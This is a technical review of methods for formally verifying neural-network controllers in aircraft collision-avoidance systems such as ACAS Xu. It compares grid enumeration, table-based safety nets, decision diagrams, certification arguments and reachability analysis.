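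Now suppose the car is 14 metres from the obstacle and moving at 12 metres per second. Without rounding, t(14) = 2 and the score is 1.2 − 2 = −0.8, so the car does not brake. With rounding, the network receives (10, 10), the score is 1, and the car brakes. The proof is correct, but it does not cover the unrounded network, which has a fault that does not appear at any grid point.

Halving the spacing of the distances adds a grid point at 15 metres, where the scores are −2 and −1, so enumeration now finds the fault. The finer controller fails to brake anywhere between 12.5 and 17.5 metres, which makes it worse than the coarse one. This happens because a denser grid follows the network more closely, including where the network is wrong.

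### The 2021 experiment

Jia and Rinard could not use the original training data. The networks' developers told them that regulations prevented its release, and suggested the open-source HCAS software instead. Jia and Rinard extended its table from three varying inputs to five, with 32 distances, 41 values for each of the two angles and four speeds for each aircraft. One network therefore has

32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672

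possible inputs. They trained a small and a large network for the setting of property 9. Most other properties lie outside this table. Property 1, for example, needs an ownship speed of at least 1,145 feet per second, and the table stops at 200.

For comparison, they ran ReluVal, a 2018 verifier that passes intervals of possible values through the network's layers. ReluVal used several processor cores, while enumeration used one.

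| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 5 layers of 50 nodes | 7 layers of 100 nodes |
| Same advisory as the table | 96.87% of entries | 98.54% of entries |
| Property 9 by ReluVal | 0.622 s | 171.239 s |
| Property 9 by enumeration (60 states) | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| All 860,672 states | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |

On the large network, enumeration was about 86,000 times faster than ReluVal for property 9. Even evaluating the entire grid, which is enough to check any property of this form, was about 200 times faster. ReluVal's time grew 275-fold from the small network to the large one, while the time to evaluate the full grid little more than doubled. The rounding step slowed the controller by about 2%.

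The modified table has seven values of τ and five previous advisories, so a complete system would need 35 networks. If each ran as fast as the large network, one core could evaluate all 35 on their full grids in about 30 seconds.

These ratios compare answers to different questions, however. ReluVal examined the unrounded network at every point of a continuous region, and enumeration examined the rounded one. The paper also reports how long the checks took, not whether the networks passed. (One sentence gives the required advisory as weak right, but the paper's statement of the property asks for strong left, as Katz and colleagues do.)

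Jia and Rinard describe the 60 states as those within the property's input limits. The angle θ may range from −0.4 to −0.14 radians, and the grid values in that range are −0.314 and −0.157. With one heading, two ownship speeds and three intruder speeds, there must be five distances to make 60 states. But any θ between −0.4 and −0.393 rounds to −0.471, which lies outside the limits, just as 26 metres rounded to 30 in the braking example. This third angle adds 30 states, so by Jia and Rinard's own definition S_P has at least 90. Checking the additional 30 would take a tiny fraction of a second, but without them the proof does not cover the whole property.

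### How current verifiers compare

The times for ReluVal date from 2021, and verifiers of unrounded networks have since become much faster. The field's annual competition still includes the original ACAS Xu networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three of the 13 tools (α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck) solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

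The results list the problems by number, not by property. The last six appear to be properties 5 to 10, since their outcomes match every verdict that Katz and colleagues reached on those properties. If so, property 9 took PyRAT 2.12 seconds, α,β-CROWN 2.24 seconds and Vibecheck 4.77 seconds. Reluplex took 99,634 seconds, or nearly 28 hours. Property 7, on which Reluplex timed out, is false, and α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds.

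The competition's times are not directly comparable with Jia and Rinard's, because the competition used machines with graphics processors and its networks have 300 hidden nodes, while theirs have 250 and 700. Still, for networks of roughly this size, a verifier can now solve the harder problem, without rounded inputs, in seconds. Speed is therefore not as strong a reason to round inputs as it was in 2021.

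### Floating-point arithmetic

Enumeration can also account for rounding errors, an advantage that faster solvers do not remove. Computers round the result of almost every arithmetic operation, so a solver that models exact real arithmetic can reach a different answer from the program on the aircraft. Jia and Rinard's method avoids this problem if the engineer runs the enumeration on the deployed implementation or an exact simulation of it, because the check then uses the same outputs that the controller will produce in operation.

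Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that the same weights can define different functions on different machines, because hardware and software libraries perform operations in different orders. In double-precision arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0 when computed from left to right, because 2⁵³ + 1 needs more digits than the format holds. The reordered sum 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that only a particular order or precision triggers, and every verifier they tested wrongly approved such networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that the common file formats for networks hide number types and numerical optimisations.

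The competition has had the same problem on a smaller scale. A counterexample very close to the boundary of a property may hold in one program and fail in another. The organisers therefore re-run each counterexample in a fixed software environment and do not penalise outputs that miss the condition by up to 10⁻⁴. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline verdicts reproducible, but that the verdicts still depend on the implementation.

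Enumeration avoids these problems only if the program is deterministic, as Jia and Rinard specify, and the tests run the network the same way the aircraft does. If parallel hardware adds numbers in a varying order, one input can produce several outputs, and a single run per grid point may miss the bad one. Jia and Rinard processed inputs in large batches on a workstation with PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. An aircraft computer that handles one input at a time might add numbers in a different order, so their runs demonstrate the procedure but do not certify any avionics.

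The rounding step needs the same care. If a measurement is almost exactly halfway between two grid values, a tiny arithmetic error can change which one it rounds to, so it is safest to include both in S_P.

### What rounding does to the controller

The most obvious objection, as in the braking example, is that the proof does not apply to the unrounded network. Bak and Tran, who extend rounding to the closed loop, make the same point about their own proofs. Jia and Rinard's answer is to put the rounded controller on the aircraft, so that the proof applies to the system that flies. This is a fair answer if the rounded controller is good enough to fly.

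Jia and Rinard rely for that on the simulations of Julian and colleagues, in which the nearest-entry rule performed acceptably. But those simulations used the table's scores, and the rounded networks choose a different advisory from the table at about 27,000 of its 860,672 entries (small network) or 12,600 (large network). The nearest-entry rule also performed worse than a large unrounded network. Over 1.5 million encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.546 × 10⁻⁴ with the table and 1.272 × 10⁻⁴ with the network, about 18% lower. Julian and colleagues attribute the improvement to the network's smoother interpolation, which rounding removes.

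The advantage was much smaller for the 45 small networks that replaced the large one. In 10 million encounters with an updated table, the best set of small networks had a collision probability of 1.451 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ for the table. That set also reversed the direction of its advice more often than the table did. Neither comparison isolates the effect of rounding, because the networks also disagree with the table at some grid points. Jia and Rinard did not test this effect directly by simulating the same network with and without rounding.

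Rounding also makes the output jump at the border between cells. This changes little for ACAS Xu, which picks one of five advisories and so has to switch abruptly somewhere. It matters more for a controller with a continuous command, such as the steering angle in the taxiing example, which contains the term −0.74p, where p is the distance from the centre line. Rounding p to the nearest half metre would make the steering angle jump by 0.37 radians, or 21 degrees, at each border, and a noisy sensor near a border could trigger the jump repeatedly. Rounding to 5 centimetres would reduce the jump to about 2 degrees.

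Sensor noise raises a less obvious problem in ACAS Xu, because the system adds up weighted scores over several possible states, whereas enumeration checks one state at a time. If strong left has the best score at every grid point in the check, it also has the best weighted sum, so a proof of property 9 carries over when all the possible states round to points in S_P. Proofs of properties 3 and 4, which say that clear of conflict is not the best advisory, do not necessarily carry over. Suppose that strong left, clear of conflict and strong right score 10, 8 and 0 in one state and 0, 8 and 10 in another, where higher is better. Clear of conflict is not the best advisory in either state, but with equal weights it averages 8, while the other two average 5. Verifiers of unrounded networks face the same problem if they check only one evaluation at a time.

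A denser grid reduces both the loss of precision and the size of the jumps. Jia and Rinard suggest that it might also improve accuracy, because the network would interpolate between table entries. Doubling the number of values for each of the five inputs would give 32 times as many states, about 27.5 million. The large network could process these in 28 seconds on one core, so computing time is not much of an obstacle for ACAS Xu. However, the new grid points have no table entries, so engineers can check the network's outputs there against written properties but not against a known correct advisory.

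The requirement for few inputs is harder to avoid. The three-dimensional drone's controller reads 20 numbers, so even ten values for each would give 10²⁰ states. Jia and Rinard suggest rounding strongly correlated inputs together, so that the grid leaves out combinations that never occur. This would help with inputs such as altitude and air pressure, but a camera image would still need too large a grid. They recommend the method only where the grid is small enough to enumerate and the application tolerates the loss of precision.

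Bak and Tran observe that a network with a rounding step behaves like a large lookup table. For ACAS Xu, the network is a compressed copy of the original table with the wrong advisory in 1.5% to 3% of its entries, all of which can be listed by enumeration.

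## The view that the decision table is the specification

An engineer who runs a network on every grid point learns which table entries the network gets wrong. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) describes a controller that uses this kind of knowledge. The controller has a "safety net" that stores the table's own decisions for the situations in which the network fails, and it uses those decisions instead of the network's output.

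The ACAS Xu table belongs to a standard that aviation authorities recognise, so Damour and colleagues treat the table as the requirement. A network is correct where it reproduces the table's decision and wrong where it does not, so nobody has to invent further properties. They consider the ten properties of Katz and colleagues too few for certification, and note that these have no explicit link to the standard. Because the table is finite and available in advance, engineers can find every disagreement before the aircraft flies. The network is then only a way to compress the table, and its mistakes increase the memory needed without reducing safety.

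This also changes how engineers train the network. They normally hold back some data to test how well a network performs on inputs outside its training set. Here the network only has to reproduce a known table, so they train and test it on the same entries, and overfitting is desirable.

The approach needs a table that covers every situation. Boeing's collision avoidance network, which learned by trial and error, had no such table. A network that matches its table exactly also repeats any unsafe decisions in it, so the match alone does not show that the table keeps aircraft apart.

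### How a safety net works

Engineers build and use the safety net of Damour and colleagues in four steps:

1. They divide the input space into boxes, using the table's values along each axis as the edges. With two inputs, each box has four table entries at its corners. With three inputs, it has eight.
2. For each box c, they collect the advisories at the corners in a set T(c). A verifier then tries to prove that N(c) ⊆ T(c), where N(c) is the set of all advisories that the network can issue anywhere in the box.
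3. They store every box for which the proof fails, together with its table entries.
4. In flight, a check module first looks for the measured state in the stored boxes. If it finds the state there, the system issues the table's advisory. Otherwise the network decides.

Suppose the table's decision is to brake at all four corners of the box with distances from 10 to 20 metres and speeds from 10 to 20 metres per second. The braking network from the previous section also brakes at the corners, but not at 14 metres and 12 metres per second. N(c) therefore contains both "brake" and "do not brake", while T(c) contains only "brake", so the box fails and goes into the store. From then on, the car brakes everywhere in the box, whatever the network computes.

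The guarantee covers every state in the divided region. A state in a stored box receives the table's advisory, and a state in any other box receives an advisory that the verifier has proved to be in T(c). The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the network is. Christensen and colleagues point out that even the worst network becomes safe in this sense if the store is large enough. In the extreme case, the store would hold the whole table and the network would never be used.

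### The 2021 design: checking whole boxes

With all five of the network's inputs, the ACAS Xu table gives 36.784 million boxes. Damour and colleagues fixed both speeds at just over 400 feet per second and considered only aircraft that had already lost vertical separation. Each speed axis has 11 intervals, so fixing the speeds divided the number of boxes by 121, leaving 304,000. They justify these speeds as the worst case most of the time, since slower aircraft receive similar decisions. This observation about the table does not prove anything about other speeds.

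Verification began with DeepPoly, a fast verifier that uses over-approximation, so it can prove that a box passes but not that it fails. This took about 15 minutes for each network design. Two slower solvers, Reluplex and Planet, then ran on the undecided boxes for 48 to 63 hours. Most of the difficult boxes were in the regions where ACAS Xu orders an avoidance manoeuvre.

The table is hard for a small network to imitate because its costs change steeply. When the intruder comes within 5,000 feet, the cost of an advisory can climb quickly from 0 to 15,000. The table also adds 4,000 to the cost of the clear-of-conflict advisory whenever the previous advisory was a turn. Damour and colleagues tried several network shapes and selected two, one with 50 nodes in every hidden layer and one whose layers shrink towards the output.

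Christensen and colleagues summarise the results for the best configurations:

| | Regular design | Tapering design |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the table | 95.4% | 95.8% |
| Memory for the networks | about 122 MB | about 218 MB |
| Memory for the safety net | 162 kB | 39 kB |

The sizes are hard to reconcile with other sources. In a talk, Pagetti (2023), one of Damour's co-authors, gave only 3 MB for all 45 ACAS Xu networks. At about 53 kB each, about 2,300 networks would fit in 122 MB. The text of the 2021 paper also gives only about 4 kB for the stored boxes in each of the two designs. Boniol and colleagues, however, estimate that the networks and safety net replacing a single table need at least 65 MB, almost all of it for the safety net. The papers therefore differ even on which part takes up more memory.

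Passing the check is a stricter requirement in some boxes than in others. In 87% of the boxes, the table allows only one advisory, so a network that passes must issue it. In the other 13%, a border between advisories runs through the box, and the network may issue any of the corner advisories at any point. If the corners include both strong left and strong right, a network could pass while issuing strong left very close to a table entry for strong right. The check can't easily be made stricter, because the table does not show where the border lies between its entries.

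### The 2026 design: checking every grid point

Christensen and colleagues store each HCAS and VCAS table entry that the networks get wrong, and use no boxes or verifiers. HCAS uses 40 networks with 53,792 table entries each, or 2.15 million in all. VCAS uses nine networks with 4,053,465 entries each, or 36.5 million in all.

A more accurate network needs a smaller store but may itself take up more memory. To find the best balance, the team varied four features of the networks:

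- the activation function applied at each node: ReLU, LeakyReLU (which lets a small fraction of negative values through) or GELU (a smooth alternative)
- the number of hidden layers: 2, 3, 5 or 7
- the number of nodes in each layer: 25, 50, 100, 150 or 200
- the training target: the scores of all the advisories, or simply 1 for the best advisory and 0 for the rest

The team trained every network five times with each of these 120 combinations. ReLU was the most reliable activation function, although recent research on other tasks had favoured the alternatives. Three to five hidden layers worked best, and more than 50 to 100 nodes per layer brought little benefit. Training on the best advisory alone typically shrank the stored share of the table by at least a factor of ten, compared with training on all the scores. Damour and colleagues had found the opposite. Christensen and colleagues think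 this is because the earlier team tried training on the best advisory alone with only one wide, tapering network.

The final systems use 100 nodes per layer, with three layers for HCAS and five for VCAS:

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the stored entries | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
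| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Average time per decision on a desktop processor | 20 µs | 46 µs |

Both systems would fit in a current flight management computer with 512 MB of memory, and both are far faster than the one decision per second that ACAS X requires. The store accounts for most of the memory used for VCAS, mainly because the software uses about 280 bytes for each entry. Christensen and colleagues calculate that 17 bytes would be enough, which would reduce the total to about 20 MiB.

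The reported savings are almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS, but both figures compare the safety net with a table of at least 4 GiB for the full ACAS X. The HCAS and VCAS tables are much smaller. For these two systems, the design saves no memory over the simplest exact alternative, which is a plain list of the best advisory for every table entry, at one byte each. That list would take up 2.1 MiB for HCAS, less than half the size of the safety net, and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than a sixth. The comparison is fair because the safety nets store no scores either.

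The full systems would need compression much more. Christensen and colleagues estimate about 1.2 billion states for each ACAS Xu network at a similar spacing, compared with 53,792 for HCAS. They caution that a production version would be considerably larger than their prototypes. Nobody has yet shown what share of such a table a network would get right.

### What the table requires between its entries

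The two designs differ most in how they treat a measured state that falls between grid points. Damour and colleagues check the whole continuous box, so the network can take the measurement unrounded. Because Christensen and colleagues check only the grid points, their system rounds every measurement to the nearest one before querying the store or the network, as does the controller that Jia and Rinard proposed.

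In the braking example, this check finds no errors and stores nothing, so the car brakes at 14 metres only because of the rounding. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee of 100% correctness applies only to the grid, and they leave extending it to the continuous space for future work.

They also describe rounding as a departure from the original tables, which they say interpolate the scores between entries. Boniol and colleagues, however, say ACAS Xu uses the nearest entry. The two rules can lead to different advisories. Suppose higher scores are better, and left scores 10 and right scores 9 at one entry, while left scores 0 and right scores 8 at the next. Two fifths of the way from the first entry to the second, the nearest-entry rule chooses left, but interpolation gives left 6 and right 8.6, so it chooses right. With more than two advisories, interpolation can choose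 one that is not the best at either entry.

Rounding each input to the nearest table entry defines the correct advisory between entries, so checking the grid is sufficient. Damour and colleagues' condition is more permissive because it accepts the advisory at any corner of the grid cell containing the input.

A third option is to check only the regions where the table leaves little doubt. Irfan, Julian and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, did this for an early prototype of ACAS sXu, the version for small drones. The prototype's table has 121 million states and takes up about 2 GB. They trained 50 small networks, which together take up 792 kB and give the same advisory as the table in 94.4% of states.

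The team grouped neighbouring entries with the same advisory into larger boxes and used Marabou to check whether the network issued that advisory throughout each box. When a box failed, they split it and checked the parts, so that one small fault would not make the whole box count as faulty. They stopped splitting once a part was down to 5% of the full range along each axis, and counted any part that still failed as entirely faulty.

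They ran this check on 45 of the networks, for a random sample of about 1% of the boxes. For the median network, the table's advisory held throughout 99.66% of the sampled volume. The figure was above 95% for 41 networks but only 67.03% for the worst, and Marabou found faults in every network. These percentages look better than the 94.4% agreement at grid points partly because they leave out the space between entries with different advisories, where a network is most likely to go wrong. Irfan and colleagues conclude that this kind of check cannot guarantee safety in flight.

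### Where the networks disagree with the table

An average over the whole table can hide errors in the situations that matter most. Boniol and colleagues compared one ACAS Xu network for each previous advisory with the operational table. They counted entries for "clear of conflict" separately from entries for turns.

| Network tested | Agreement where the table's advisory is clear of conflict | Agreement where the table orders a turn |
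|---|---|---|
| First | 97.76% | 57.44% |
| Second | 96.58% | 69.95% |
| Third | 92.30% | 68.53% |
| Fourth | 98.54% | 59.58% |
| Fifth | 98.22% | 59.87% |

If 95% of a table's entries are clear of conflict, a network that gets 98% of those right but only 60% of the turns still agrees with the table on about 96% of all entries. ACAS Xu is close to this case beyond 10,000 feet, where Damour and colleagues report that 95% of the advisories are clear of conflict. Within 5,000 feet, only 15% are clear of conflict, while 38% are strong left and 36% are strong right.

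However, the low figures may not measure how badly the networks learned. Boniol and colleagues never state that the networks were trained on the table they were compared with, and there are signs that they were not. The networks cover nine values of τ, while the operational table has ten, so some of the disagreement may come from later changes to the table. They also do not say whether they tested each network only at the value of τ for which it was built. Testing at other values would exaggerate the errors.

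The general pattern, that agreement with the table falls as the aircraft get closer together, is still credible because Damour and colleagues saw it in networks that they trained and tested on the same table. At very short range, the advisories have nearly equal scores, so a small error can change which one ranks best. A safety net corrects such errors wherever they occur, but it has to store more of the table at short range, where the networks agree with it least.

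### An exact copy without a network

If the table is the specification, a compression method that makes no errors is better than one whose errors need correcting. Boniol and colleagues propose binary decision diagrams, which replace the table with a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the input.

An example table has eight distances and eight speeds, each identified by three bits. Its decision is to brake if the distance is in the lower half and the speed is in the upper half. A full tree that asks about all six bits would have 64 endpoints. Only the first bit of each value matters, so a decision diagram needs just two questions. More generally, the diagram leaves out questions that make no difference and merges identical parts. The result is much smaller than the table but gives the same answer for every entry.

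For ACAS Xu, Boniol and colleagues number the values along each axis and write the numbers in Gray code, a form of binary in which neighbouring numbers differ in a single bit. Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so Gray code creates more identical parts to merge. The encoding uses 4 bits each for τ and the two speeds, and 6 bits each for the distance and the two angles, or 30 bits in all.

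They then built one diagram for each advisory to determine whether a given state has that advisory. For the table with a previous advisory of strong right, automatically searching for a better order of questions reduced their number from 902,180 to 483,638. The team confirmed that every state belongs to exactly one of the five diagrams, so they could discard the largest and assign its advisory to any state that belonged to none of the other four. They converted the diagrams into about 1.5 million lines of C code and compared the code's output with every entry in the table.

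The table below gives their results for memory and for speed on a desktop computer. The memory figures are for one previous advisory, and the times come from 10 million random states.

| | Memory | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 944 MB | 123 µs | 7,964 µs |
| Networks alone | 0.5 MB | 1.6 µs | 3,010 µs |
| Networks with safety net | at least 65 MB | not measured | not measured |
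| Decision diagram | 1.8 to 2.8 MB | 0.45 µs | 2,640 µs |

Part of the reduction in size comes from leaving out the scores. Boniol and colleagues estimate that a table of advisories alone would need about 94 MB. The diagrams are 34 to 52 times smaller than that, and several hundred times smaller than the table with scores. Even the smaller figure is a large reduction, and it introduces no errors.

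The exact timings are less reliable. The shortest time recorded for a network was 0.009 microseconds, too short for a desktop processor to do the roughly 13,000 multiplications involved. On four small embedded computers, the diagrams took 3 to 7 microseconds on average and the networks took 72 to 514. On a programmable chip, no decision took longer than 2.2 microseconds. All these times are negligible for a system that decides once a second, so the diagrams' more important advantages are their small size and exact agreement with the table.

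The main drawback is that the diagrams contain no scores. ACAS Xu needs scores to choose an advisory when there are several intruders and to weigh possible states when its sensors are uncertain. Boniol and colleagues acknowledge the problem with several intruders and estimate that storing scores would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger. Christensen and colleagues' safety nets have the same limitation because they learn only which advisory is best. A network trained on all the scores can still supply approximations of them.

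The diagrams also make it easy to check properties of the table itself. An engineer builds one diagram for the states that a property covers and another for the required advisory, then checks whether any state meets the first condition but violates the second. Boniol and colleagues checked the ten properties of Katz and colleagues this way, for every previous advisory to which they could apply. Property 8, which one of the networks had failed, holds in the table, so the network was at fault, as the view that the table is the specification would suggest.

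Some of the other results raise problems for that view. The table violates property 5 when the previous advisory is weak right or strong right, and property 7 when it is weak left or weak right. Boniol and colleagues ask whether the table or the properties then define correct behaviour. Katz and colleagues stated both properties only for a previous advisory of clear of conflict, and the table satisfies them in that case, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. Boniol and colleagues also report violations of properties 1 and 2. These properties concern scores, which the diagrams do not contain, so the team must have checked modified versions. Even so, anyone who uses the table as the specification has to accept its decisions even when an expert would expect different ones.

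### The argument for certification

Aviation authorities approve a system based on evidence that it meets their requirements. Damour and colleagues organise this evidence as an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks a large claim into smaller ones and supports each with test results, proofs or documents. Their case has 120 elements, and its central claims are that the table defines the required behaviour, that formal verification finds every box in which the network may depart from it, and that the safety net takes over in those boxes.

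They also consider the objection that agreement with a standardised table may not be enough to show that the new system is acceptable, because nobody can trace how a network reaches its decisions. They respond by simulating encounters with both the hybrid system and the original table and comparing the results. This is a sensible precaution, but it weakens the claim that agreement with the table is sufficient.

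Christensen and colleagues compare their safety net with the objectives in EASA's machine learning guidance, known as Issue 02. LM objectives apply to the trained model, and IMP objectives apply to the version that runs on the aircraft.

| Objective | What the applicant must do | How the safety net is meant to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | Give measurable bounds on how well the model generalises | The check covers every grid point, so there are no unseen inputs |
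| LM-10, IMP-11 | Verify the model against its requirements | The check compares every output with the table |
| LM-12, IMP-09 | Show that the model is stable throughout its operating domain | The check includes all edge and corner cases on the grid |
| LM-13, IMP-10 | Show that the model is robust in adverse conditions | As for stability; a range check detects inputs outside the grid |
| LM-16 | Confirm that verification is complete | The number of grid points is known exactly |

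The argument is strongest for LM-04 and LM-10. Statistical bounds on generalisation are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. The safety net replaces them with an exact result of zero error on unseen inputs, because rounding ensures that the network never receives any.

The argument is less convincing for stability and robustness. Agreement with the table shows that each grid point has the right advisory, but not that a small change in the measurements has a small effect. If two neighbouring entries are turns in opposite directions, a little sensor noise near the border between them can reverse the advisory. The safety net reproduces this behaviour. For the IMP objectives, engineers would also have to repeat the check on the aircraft's own software and processor, as they would with Jia and Rinard's enumeration.

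In 2026 EASA published a proposed Issue 03 of the guidance and invited comments until 12 August. The new version also covers reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation that may operate with no human present (EASA, 2026). It splits LM-04 into one objective for bounds established in advance and another for bounds confirmed afterwards. Christensen and colleagues consider this an advantage because their check satisfies the second objective directly. But they concede that statistical bounds are still too loose to satisfy the first for large networks, so an applicant would still need EASA to accept some other argument for it.

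The industry standard is not finished either. Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues applied a draft of it to the ACAS Xu hybrid in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022). They warned that they had interpreted the draft freely and that parts of their argument might have to change with the final text. StandICT.eu's *EUROCAE WG114 / SAE G34 Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* lists the document as a process standard under its earlier name, AS6983. It has since become ARP6983, a recommended practice, in the United States and ED-324 in Europe.

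The draft opened to public comment on 1 August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). Slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target publication date of June 2026. The target has since slipped to the end of December, and EUROCAE plans a companion document on use cases for June 2027.

Even after publication, the first version may not cover a system like ACAS Xu, because it will leave out the two highest assurance levels. Christensen and colleagues warn that a wrong advisory could be catastrophic, and aviation standards reserve the highest level for software whose failure would be catastrophic. Decision diagrams might avoid this problem. They contain nothing learned from data, so engineers could presumably certify them as ordinary software under DO-178C.

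## The view that only whole regions of states can prove safety

Copying the ACAS Xu table exactly or rounding the network's inputs cannot prove that two aircraft will stay apart. Rounding limits the inputs the network can receive, but the aircraft still fly through the states between grid points. Proponents of reachability analysis conclude that a safety proof must cover those states directly, because no finite number of tests can rule out a failure at an untested state. They divide the states into cells and trace each whole cell through the network and the plant, computing bounds that hold everywhere in the cell. The grid still determines which cells to analyse, but the evidence of safety comes from the bounds.

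Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, measured what dense sampling can miss. They trained a network for the mountain car problem with three possible commands: accelerate left, accelerate right or do neither. They divided the car's positions and speeds into 341,523 cells and looked for every command the network could issue in each cell. Taking a hundred random samples per cell, or about 34 million in all, they found 344,126 combinations of cell and command in 173 seconds. With the verifier ReluVal, they found 344,127, one more than with sampling, in 73 seconds.

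The samples missed one command in one cell. An analysis without even that one command would not cover every trajectory, and nothing in the samples alone showed that it was missing.

### The loop, step by step

Most cell-based methods follow the same procedure:

1. Split the set of starting states into cells.
2. Bound the network's output over each whole cell. If the controller chooses from a few commands, the result is a list of every command it might issue there.
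3. For each of those commands, bound the plant's motion over one control period. One bound covers every state that the plant passes through during the period, and must not touch the unsafe set. A tighter bound covers the states at the end of the period.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 from the new states until the time horizon ends.
5. If a bound touches the unsafe set, split the starting cell into smaller cells and try again.

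Clavière and colleagues prove by induction that their version is sound. If the cells at the start of a period contain every reachable state, and the bounds on the network and the plant cover all their possible behavior, the cells at the end of the period also contain every reachable state.

### One step by interval arithmetic

Suppose x is a car's sideways distance from the lane centre in metres, and a network sets the car's sideways speed u in metres per second. The plant is x′ = u. The network issues a new command every half second, so the offset at the end of a period is

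x⁺ = x + 0.5·u.

The network has two neurons:

u = 1 − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1).

Within a metre of the centre, this gives u = −x, which moves the car back towards the centre. Further out, the speed stays at 1 metre per second.

The car starts somewhere between 0 and 2 metres from the centre, and there is a barrier at 2.2 metres. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a range and combines the ends of the ranges:

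- x + 1 lies between 1 and 3, so the first neuron's output does too.
- x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so the second neuron's output lies between 0 and 1.
- u lies between 1 − 3 + 0 = −2 and 1 − 1 + 1 = 1.
- x⁺ lies between 0 + 0.5·(−2) = −1 and 2 + 0.5·1 = 2.5.

This range includes the barrier, so the step doesn't prove the car is safe. The car actually ends up between 0 and 1.5 metres from the centre. The bound is loose partly because interval arithmetic allows both neurons to output 1 at once, although the first does so only when x = 0 and the second only when x = 2. It also pairs the largest offset with the largest outward speed, but the network never steers outwards from that offset.

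Splitting the starting range makes the bound tighter:

| Number of cells | Bound on x⁺ | Excess at each end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 to 2.5 | 1 m |
| 2 | −0.5 to 2 | 0.5 m |
| 4 | −0.25 to 1.75 | 0.25 m |
| Exact range | 0 to 1.5 | none |

Two cells are enough to prove that the car misses the barrier. In both, the upper bound on u is 0, so the car never moves outwards during the half second.

A verifier can also tighten the bound without more cells by tracking how u depends on x. Between 0 and 1 metre, the first neuron is always active and the second is always inactive, so u is exactly −x and x⁺ is 0.5·x. The range of x⁺ is therefore 0 to 0.5 metres, compared with −0.5 to 1 metre from interval arithmetic.

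### From uniform cells to guided splitting

Xiang and Johnson (2018), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*, knew of no earlier method for analysing closed loops with neural network controllers. Theirs divides the network's inputs into equal boxes and bounds the output one layer at a time. Each neuron computes

φ(w₁η₁ + … + wₙηₙ + θ),

where the η's are its inputs, the w's are weights, θ is a constant called the bias, and φ is an activation function such as ReLU. The usual activation functions never decrease, so the smallest weighted sum gives the smallest output.

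Finding that sum is a linear program, the minimisation of a linear expression under linear constraints. For a box the solution is simple. Take the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight. The opposite choices give the largest sum. This is the same calculation as in the lane example. (The formula printed in the 2018 paper adds the bias once for every input instead of just once, an error that the 2020 version below does not repeat.)

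On a network with two inputs and seven hidden neurons, the computation took 0.06 seconds with 100 boxes and 0.38 seconds with 2,500, which gave a tighter result. Xiang and Johnson then proved that a closed loop of a plant with two state variables and a five-neuron network with random weights was safe for ten steps. Their algorithm can return "safe" or "uncertain", but not "unsafe".

Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems*, use samples to avoid splitting input cells unnecessarily. They run the network on sampled inputs and find the smallest box that contains all the outputs. They then bound the output over each input cell. If the bound lies inside the sampled box, they don't split the cell, because the overall output range must include that box anyway. If the bound extends beyond the box, they halve the cell and check both halves,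 down to a chosen minimum width.

The samples only determine where to split. Poorly chosen samples can slow the calculation, but they cannot make the result unsound, because every input still belongs to some cell.

In a test on a network that predicts the position of a two-jointed robot arm, 1,000 samples reduced the number of cells from 16,384 to 397 and the time from 4.4 seconds to 0.14, without changing the resulting bounds on the arm's position. Xiang and colleagues also analysed an adaptive cruise control system in which the car ahead suddenly brakes. The cars start 83 to 86 metres apart at about 30 metres per second. They proved that for the first five seconds the gap stays above the required minimum, which is 10 metres plus the distance the rear car covers in 1.4 seconds.

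### The first proofs for collision avoidance

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) applied cell-based reachability to HCAS and VCAS, the simplified systems for horizontal and vertical manoeuvres. Their version of HCAS has 40 networks, each with five hidden layers of 25 nodes. The ownship flies at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185.

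The whole state space was divided into 74.1 million cells, with smaller cells for states near a collision. ReluVal then checked whether each network could give each of the five advisories in each cell. These 14.8 billion queries took 227 CPU-hours, or about 55 microseconds each.

The analysis starts 80 seconds before the aircraft lose vertical separation, with the intruder at any position and heading. At every step it adds new intruders at the edge of sensor range. By the time vertical separation is lost, no reachable cell contains a near mid-air collision. After another 115 seconds the reachable set stops changing, so the proof covers all future time. The aircraft stay at least 1,046 feet apart. The analysis of VCAS used only 653,600 cells and 5.54 CPU-hours, and its reachable set also stopped changing without containing a collision.

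Clavière and colleagues object that this method is not entirely sound, because it checks the aircraft's positions only once a second. For HCAS, the aircraft appear to stay outside the 500-foot collision radius between checks. At these speeds they can get at most 385 feet closer in a second, which would leave them 661 feet apart.

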